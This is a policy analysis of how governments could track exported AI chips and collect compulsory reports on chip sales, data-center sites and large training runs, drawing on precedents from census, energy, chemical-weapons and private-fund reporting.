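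A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. One would expect a delay of 40 milliseconds from a chip in Shanghai, but a congested network in Johor could also cause it. The government would have to repeat the test, use other servers or send an inspector. The test is also harder to use near borders, because every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the possible distance. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a server there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out a chip across the border.

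The system would be cheap by the standards of the chip industry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. The main weakness is that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Nvidia already has software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. During development, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as an optional update that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI chips) outside the United States. The tool will verify the identity and location of Nvidia's products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia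 tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

Nvidia's technical checks currently cover more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is probably less than 2 percent of Nvidia's recent chips, since it had sold 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. TechRadar also reports that Nvidia plans physical inspections after delivery but hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers that don't comply.

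With wide coverage, such a system could help with cases like Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Investigators could account for the chips that responded from Malaysia and concentrate on those that did not respond. The system would not help with remote access, because a chip in Johor sends the same response whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill in the US Congress would require checks on exported chips. The original version would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days of becoming law (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (*Chip Security Act*, 2025).

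The bill is close to becoming law. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, giving it the last approval it needed from congressional leaders, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not passed the defense bill as of December 4, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The version Huizenga (2026) offered to the House in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is much more flexible than the original. The Commerce Department would study the options, report to Congress within 210 days and issue a final rule within a year. Companies might be able to comply through on-site audits, statements from a trusted operator that all its chips are accounted for, or signal-delay checks. The text doesn't direct the department to require off-switches or physical changes to chips, and it exempts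 chips in the United States.

One clause would let the department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide the information. This matters more for public knowledge of computing power than the tracking method, because the record would be the first official register of exported AI chips. It would not give a world total, since most AI computing power is in the United States.

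Supporters see the bill mainly as a way to stop smuggling. Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee, argued that the United States needs confidence that exported chips don't reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter from six companies that expect better verification to bring faster export approvals and more sales. These benefits would depend on BIS approving more licenses for chips it can track, which the June text only asks the department to consider.

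The chip industry's main association opposed the bill, calling the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA 2026). In a joint letter, CCIA and other technology trade associations asked lawmakers to evaluate the options with NIST, the government's standards institute, before requiring anything. These objections applied more strongly to the 2025 version, because the June text begins with a study and accepts ordinary audits. Nvidia also now promotes its own tracking software. In 2025 Transformer quoted Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that there was no evidence of diversion, but his Senate testimony in December 2026 contradicted this.

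Concerns about privacy and trust are harder to answer. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have commercial reasons to track chips, but argues that a government mandate would suggest that US control is growing and raise doubts about the privacy and security of American technology. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that a badly calibrated policy could erode trust in US chips. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether tracking features could be used as backdoors, which Nvidia denies.

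A signal-delay check by itself reveals only which chip answered and roughly where it is. The proposed register is more sensitive, because it would link each chip to a named user and keep the whole list in one place. The bill could make the register less sensitive by letting the department record each chip's country or region, and ask for the exact address only when a check fails.

### What only hardware can measure

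Without any new hardware, a government can learn how many chips a site has, who owns them and who rents them. It can't independently measure how many operations a developer has performed on its own chips, because the developer writes the logs. It also can't track a chip that has left its declared site, unless the chip can still respond to queries.

Chips could count their own operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they don't resist tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals for a protected counter that works like prepaid credit and stops the chip when the credit runs out. The circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such functions and another four years for them to become widespread. If work began in early 2027, they would be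 widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says engineers could probably design and test one kind of add-on processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

A remote off-switch adds control but not much information, so a regulator that only wants to verify the size of a training run doesn't need one. Whoever held the key could threaten to shut down another country's data centers, and many governments would refuse to buy chips with this switch.

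New functions would also not cover the chips already sold, and a tiny share of those would be enough for a large training run. Governments would need to keep an inventory of these older chips for as long as they remain useful, or get their owners to install the add-on processors.

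## How other fields collect confidential industry data, and a design for AI computing power

Chips that keep a protected count of their own operations are years away, but companies already have records of the chips they have sold, installed and used, and a government can require them to report those figures. Regulators in other industries have collected equally sensitive data for decades, with mixed results, and designers of a system for AI can learn from their mistakes.

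### The 2021 survey of the chip industry

In 2021 carmakers were idling factories for lack of chips, and the US government didn't know where the bottlenecks were. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) gave chip designers, manufacturers, distributors and customers around the world 45 days to answer a list of questions. It asked sellers to name the top three customers for each product with a large backlog and estimate each customer's share of that product's sales. It also asked how many days of stock they held and where they made and packaged each product. A government would ask much the same questions about AI chips.

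Answering was voluntary, though Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned companies that she could compel them if they didn't cooperate. The Commerce Department contradicted itself on confidentiality. Its public notice promised not to publish proprietary information that companies marked correctly. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement for Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, written for the White House budget office, said that there were "no assurances of confidentiality" and that the public could review everything submitted. Companies that read both documents had good reason to leave out their customers' names.

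The bureau expected 100 replies, each taking about four hours and costing about $148. The Department of Commerce received more than 150, including some from nearly every major chip producer, and learned that buyers' median demand was as much as 17 percent higher than in 2019. But TSMC announced that its reply contained no customer-specific data. The survey therefore produced industry-wide figures but didn't show who buys the chips, at least for the most important foundry. It also ran only once, so it couldn't show how sales changed afterwards.

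### Answers that the government may use only for statistics

Statistical agencies usually offer companies a stronger promise. They say they will use companies' answers to calculate totals and averages, and won't pass those answers to tax collectors, prosecutors or competitors. The promise is meant to get honest answers, but US officials have repeatedly tried to get around it.

Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, trace these attempts back to the early Census Bureau. A 1909 law restricted companies' census returns to statistical purposes but did not protect individuals' answers. During the First World War, officials used those answers to find men who had failed to register for the draft. In the 1920s the bureau regularly gave tax officials the ages of children to help them enforce a tax on businesses that used child labor. In 1942 Congress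 set aside the protection for companies, and until 1947 the Commerce Department could share their returns with any agency that needed them for the war.

The U.S. Supreme Court found another gap in 1961. It ruled in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* that census secrecy bound government officials but didn't protect the copies of its census reports that a company kept in its files, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could demand them. Congress closed this gap the following year.

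Energy data had weaker protection. Congress created EIA in 1977, partly because many lawmakers thought missing data had worsened the energy crisis, according to Lawson, Holt and Ratner's *The U.S. Energy Information Administration*. EIA soon ordered 27 large energy companies to report on their finances and operations. Eight of them sued and lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware (*Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*, 1979). The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal (*Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*, 1981). Justice Powell dissented, objecting that the companies had to answer 7,200 separate requests and that the Department of Energy passed the data on to agencies that could prosecute them.

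About ten years later, the Justice Department asked EIA for individual companies' data to investigate suspected price-fixing by oil companies. EIA refused, and the department closed its investigation without the data. But in March 1991, as Anderson and Seltzer recount, the department issued a decision that EIA must give company data to any federal agency that requests it for official use. Companies that had answered EIA's surveys believing it was a statistical agency learned that prosecutors could read their answers.

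A 2002 law known as CIPSEA lets an agency rule this out in advance by pledging to use companies' answers only for statistics. Any employee who then discloses a company's answers can be jailed or fined up to $250,000, as EIA tells the companies it surveys. A speaker at a 2003 American Statistical Association meeting explained that any federal agency can make the pledge, not just statistical agencies, but that the agency then "cannot get out of it".

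That pledge would cause a problem for data on AI chips. Suppose EIA used it to collect Nvidia's sales to each customer and each customer's count of the Nvidia chips it has. EIA might find that a company reported tens of thousands fewer chips than it had bought, a gap like the one at Megaspeed. EIA's staff couldn't tell export-control officials, and they couldn't publish the gap if readers could work out which company it concerned.

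If BIS held the same data, it could open an investigation, but companies would know this and might answer less candidly. However, the pledge only encourages honesty in companies worried about competitors, tax officials or antitrust lawyers. A smuggler has no reason to answer truthfully to either BIS or EIA. The pledge is valuable for counting the chips of law-abiding companies, but for catching diversion, the government gives up a lot by making it and gains almost nothing.

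Statistical agencies also have to withhold some totals. EIA suppresses any figure in a table from which a reader could closely estimate one company's answer (EIA 2003). Agencies would often have to withhold totals for AI chips, because so few companies make them. Suppose three designers sell 90,000, 8,000 and 2,000 chips in a country. If EIA published the total of 100,000, the second-largest seller could subtract its own 8,000 and estimate the leader's sales at 92,000, which is only about 2 percent too high.

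Agencies can also keep too much data confidential. When EIA proposed keeping more data on individual power plants confidential, FTC staff (2001) urged it to weigh the costs and benefits first. Keeping the location of a large AI data center confidential could similarly be excessive, since anyone can see the building.

### Declarations by chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires governments to declare chemical plants that could contribute to weapons, even if their purpose is peaceful. Phosgene, for example, was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Governments must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year. Companies report to an authority in their own country, which sends the declarations to the OPCW, the organization in The Hague that carries out inspections under the treaty.

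National law makes this compulsory. In Britain, any company, university or individual that works with certain toxic chemicals must give the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero information when it demands it, and must let OPCW inspectors in. The treaty also has detailed rules on how the OPCW classifies and handles confidential declarations.

Governments have been less reliable about meeting deadlines. The OPCW adopted a decision on late declarations, but its director-general still has to report on the problem, as in the *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). The figures also often don't match. Both the exporting and the importing country declare trade in certain chemicals, and their numbers can differ for the same reasons as customs records. More than 25 years after the treaty took effect, officials from 128 countries discussed how to resolve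 such discrepancies, among other things, at an annual meeting (OPCW, 2025).

A false declaration can go uncorrected for years even when inspectors are looking for it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and 19 issues with its declaration remained unresolved at the end of 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The declaration covered a weapons program, which a government has far more reason to hide than a plastics factory, and a secret training run would be closer to the weapons program in this respect.

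### Confidential reports by private funds

Before the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators knew little about hedge funds and other private funds. Congress responded with a 2010 law that led to Form PF, a confidential report on each fund's operations and strategy. Investment advisers registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must file it if they manage at least $150 million in private funds, according to an SEC fact sheet. The data go to two market regulators and a council that monitors risks to the whole financial system, and the public sees only combined statistics.

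Form PF is probably the best model for AI companies' reports, because the regulators who receive it can act on what they read. But it doesn't cover every large investor. The investment firm Archegos didn't have to register with the SEC or file Form PF because it managed one family's fortune, and its collapse in 2021 cost its banks more than $10 billion. A reporting rule that applied only to cloud companies would similarly miss a developer that owns its chips.

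The form has also become politically contested. In 2024 the regulators adopted amendments that require more detail, including funds' exposure to particular countries, currencies and industries, as described in CIO's *SEC Again Postpones Disclosure Deadline for Private Investment Funds*. The amendments were due to take effect in March 2025, but the regulators have postponed them four times, most recently to July 2027, according to Deloitte's *SEC Chairman Announces Further Extension of Compliance Date*.

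In April 2026 the regulators proposed to raise the $150 million threshold considerably and drop some of the questions. According to Latham & Watkins' *SEC and CFTC Propose Significant Amendments to Private Fund Reporting Requirements*, the regulators believe the remaining data would still be enough to assess risks to the financial system. If they are right, they could have assessed those risks without requiring many of the smaller funds to file.

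Mayer Brown (2026) adds that under the proposal, SEC staff would review every threshold about once every five years. That would be far too slow for AI. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would grow more than 3,000-fold in five years.

### A minimal set of reports

These cases suggest asking a few large companies a few questions, making the answers compulsory, and deciding before the first form goes out whether the government may use them for enforcement. A minimal system could look like this:

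| | Chip sales | Sites | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Chip designers | Owners of at least 100,000 H100-equivalents | Developers |
| What they report | Chips delivered, by model, buyer, delivery country and declared final country | For each site: address, chips by model, IT power, largest cluster, largest user | Expected compute, dates and location of any run above 10^27 FLOP; the actual figure afterwards |
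| When | Every quarter | Twice a year, for a fixed date | Before the run starts and after it ends |
| Who receives it | Export-control agency | Export-control agency | AI safety regulator |

Chip designers would have to report the chips they deliver to their own data centers, since otherwise most of Google's TPUs would be missing. The agency would need each buyer's name to compare the chips sold with the chips at each site. Everyone must also use the same list of chip models and the same identifier for each company. Otherwise, the agency will spend its time on bookkeeping discrepancies like those that occupy the OPCW's members.

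The threshold of 10^27 FLOP for training runs is ten times the one in American laws and proposals. It would keep the number of notices small but would miss efficient models. Developers could make up for much of this by also reporting their total compute for research and training once a year. A company that already notifies the European Commission could send a copy of that notification, provided it arrives before training starts.

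EIA should continue its separate survey of smaller data centers under the statistical pledge. The export-control agency could give EIA the reports from the large owners so that EIA can calculate national totals, but EIA would never give the agency individual survey answers. This would limit enforcement against small sites, but there are more than a thousand of them and EIA depends on their cooperation.

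The United States could require foreign owners to report as a condition of buying its chips. BIS already demands information about some data centers' customers before it allows a sale.

### How much the first five owners would cover

Ownership of AI computing power is concentrated enough that few companies need to file site reports. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of seven companies' holdings with a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The estimates for the five hyperscalers are reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), and the other two are for CoreWeave and xAI.

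| Owner added | H100-equivalents | Cumulative share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 42% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 55% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 66% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 76% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 78% |

After these seven, each new respondent adds very little. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialized AI cloud companies in the United States and Europe combined. If that holds for computing power, those 15 would together add at most 4 percentage points, or less than a third of a point each on average.

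Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, and they wouldn't report to the US government. Smuggled chips are probably about another 3 percent, and nobody will report those. The remaining 10 percent, roughly, belongs to many smaller or less well-known owners, including companies that build data centers with backing from non-US governments.

The threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would keep the number of respondents manageable. Owners other than the seven companies in the table held about 4.35 million in total, so at most 43 of them could have held 100,000 or more, and the real number was surely much smaller. The world's stock is growing fast, so the government should review the threshold every year.

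Raising the threshold in step with the world's stock of chips would keep the number of respondents steady, but a cluster of 100,000 chips can complete a 10^26 FLOP run in two weeks no matter how many chips others own. If the government is worried about that capability, it should keep the threshold fixed and let the number of respondents grow.

Even fewer companies would need to file sales reports. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD designed about 97 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's total, assuming Chinese designers account for about 670,000 H100-equivalents of it. The total excludes custom chips from companies such as Microsoft and Meta, but those companies would have to declare them in their site reports.

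Asking only the developers would cover much less. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31 percent of all chips sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that these developers probably use less than half of the world's operating capacity. Governments need developers' notices to learn about training runs, but the notices can't replace a count of chips.

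### Which errors the reports would remove

Each report would replace a different assumption in the public estimates:

| Error in public estimates | Report that would remove it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip prices and models: Blackwell count 15% too low, first Trainium2 count 80% too high | Sales | Chips from Chinese designers |
| Country: billing through Singapore | Sales | Resale and smuggling after delivery |
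| Owner: about a quarter of Nvidia's computing power unassigned | Sales and sites | Chips resold to small owners |
| Chip models and power at each site | Sites | Sites in China; owners below the threshold |
| Each developer's share of its parent's or provider's chips | Sites, in part | Sites that many users share |
| Training compute: off by a factor of 3 to 31 | Training runs | Undeclared runs; differences in counting |

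Public estimates of who buys Nvidia's chips are rougher than their precise figures suggest. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year. The research firm Omdia later estimated that Meta had bought 224,000 Nvidia AI chips. Meta never said whether it had met its goal, so Epoch AI had to weigh the two numbers against Meta's capital spending. Epoch AI also assumes that Amazon and Google had equal shares of Nvidia's 2025 sales, because it has too little evidence to separate them. Nvidia could resolve these uncertainties by reporting its sales by customer in one quarterly filing.

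A few disclosures can make estimates much more precise. Using CoreWeave's figures for chips and power, Epoch AI estimates the company's computing capacity at 811,000 to 866,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent interval). The upper end is only 7 percent above the lower end, whereas in most of the sales intervals it is about double. The CoreWeave interval depends on assumptions about chip models and may be too narrow, but even if it were three times as wide, the estimate would be unusually precise.

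The same pattern appears among developers. Epoch AI's upper estimate for Meta's AI laboratory is 2.7 times its lower one, compared with 1.3 times for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). SpaceXAI had most of its chips in two large data centers that outsiders could study. Meta's laboratory shares a much larger stock of chips with the company's advertising and recommendation systems, and outsiders don't know how Meta divides them.

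Site reports would only partly fix that. If Meta lists its laboratory as the largest user of a site, the government still won't know whether the laboratory has 55 or 95 percent of the chips. An obvious addition is to ask for the percentage, which Meta would need to work out for its own planning anyway.

The greatest benefit may come from comparing the reports with each other, because this could reveal discrepancies that no single report would show. If designers had delivered 3 million H100-equivalents to a company in the past two years and it declared only 2.5 million, the other 500,000 could be in transit, in storage or gone. The agency could ask about the difference within months and use random inspections to check the answer.

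### Sharing the data with allies

AI chips pass through several allied countries before they reach a data center, so no government sees the whole supply chain. In the 2021 survey, the US government tried to question companies around the world directly. Chipmakers and officials in South Korea and Taiwan objected to giving Washington customer lists, and a compulsory survey would meet stronger resistance.

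The chemical treaty's procedure avoids this. If each government collected reports from companies on its own territory, Samsung would report its memory sales to South Korea, and TSMC would report its wafers to Taiwan. The governments could then exchange totals by chip model and destination. For example, they could check Nvidia's sales report against Taiwan's figure for wafers made for Nvidia.

If a country has only one large buyer, however, the national total effectively reveals that buyer's order. Governments would have to treat such totals as company secrets and agree on penalties for leaking them. They should exchange individual companies' records only when they need them to find out why totals disagree.

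The choice of agency also affects how widely the data can be shared. If EIA collects data under the statistical pledge, it can't give a company's answers to an ally's investigators. Data that BIS collects under export law are easier to share, at least inside the US government. The Department of Justice concluded in an old opinion that other federal agencies could receive most confidential export information. Sharing with foreign governments needs its own legal basis, and a law that sets up the reports should provide one.

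China wouldn't take part in any of this. The chemical treaty includes rivals because they accept the same duties and inspectors. No comparable treaty exists for AI chips, and until one does, allied reports would help measure China's computing power only by showing how many foreign chips are unaccounted for.

### More reporting, existing powers or none

The Future of Life Institute's requests and the draft treaty on superintelligence go much further than this minimum. The best argument for going further is that a small hidden share of the world's chips is enough for a large training run. A system that covers 78 percent would therefore fall far short of what is needed to verify a ban, though it would be adequate for judging export controls and planning for growth.

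The government doesn't need a new law for the first round of questions. The Commerce Department could send chip designers and owners a mandatory survey like the one it sent developers in 2024, and BIS already receives reports on some shipments. A survey could start in early 2027, while a bill might take years. But the government still needs a law to keep the data coming, because a program that depends on one president's priorities can end as quickly as the last one did, and a gap of several years makes a statistical series much less useful.

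Opponents of new reporting object to the burden and doubt that the government will use what it collects. SEC chairman Paul Atkins, for example, calls earlier amendments to Form PF "overly burdensome" in a statement from the SEC. Omaar's objection to compute thresholds is a reason to doubt the rules for training runs, but it doesn't apply to counting chips for export controls or power planning.

The burden of a minimal system would be small. Suppose four designers file every quarter, 50 owners file twice a year, and developers send 40 notices a year. If each of these 156 filings takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, together they would cost about $620,000 a year. Even ten times that amount would equal the price of only about 200 H100s. Experience with Form PF suggests that the burden will grow as regulators add questions, so the law should require them to justify each addition.

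The risk of theft is a much stronger objection. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and traded on company announcements that were not yet public. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China got into Commerce Secretary Raimondo's email account. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that AI companies send it their training plans by email.

A government can reduce this risk by collecting less. The site report above leaves out details of guards, network security and where a developer keeps its model's weights, which would help a thief. Satellite images already reveal most large sites, so their addresses are less sensitive than notices of future training runs. The regulator should keep those notices on a separate system that isn't connected to the internet. Even then, rivals could learn a good deal from a stolen list of which developer uses which site.

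The fear that officials will put the data to new uses has the most historical support. Officials did this with census returns in both world wars, and in 1991 the Justice Department claimed the right to do it with EIA's surveys. A law could forbid the use of chip reports in tax and antitrust cases, with criminal penalties like those that back the statistical pledge. But Congress suspended such protections in 1942, and it could do so again in a crisis over AI. Companies should assume that the promise will hold in normal times but might not in a war.

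### Protecting employees who report violations

A company that wants to hide a training run can leave it out of its reports. But a large run involves engineers, data center staff and people who pay the bills, and any of these employees could tell a regulator.

If 50 people know about a hidden run and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 5 percent, the overall chance would rise to 92 percent. Both figures are too high, because a company would choose loyal people for a secret project and they would influence each other's decisions, but the comparison still shows why modest protection could have a large effect.

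US law lets employees disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of the law. If developers have no duty to report a training run, keeping it secret isn't a violation, and an employee who reveals it may have no protection. A reporting duty would therefore make whistleblowing safer as well as more useful. California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents, so it probably wouldn't cover a technician who notices 50,000 undeclared chips.

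Paying whistleblowers can also help. The 2010 law that led to Form PF lets the SEC give them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The same formula would pay nothing for a single violation of SB 53, because the maximum penalty is exactly $1 million. It would also do little against a shell company with no assets, so a program for chip smuggling would need a fund that pays for good information even when the government collects nothing.

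Tips can't replace regular reports, since no employee knows how many chips a country has, and some tips will be mistaken or malicious. A regulator that has sales and site reports can check a tip against them within hours. Without those reports, it would first have to find out how many chips the company was supposed to have.
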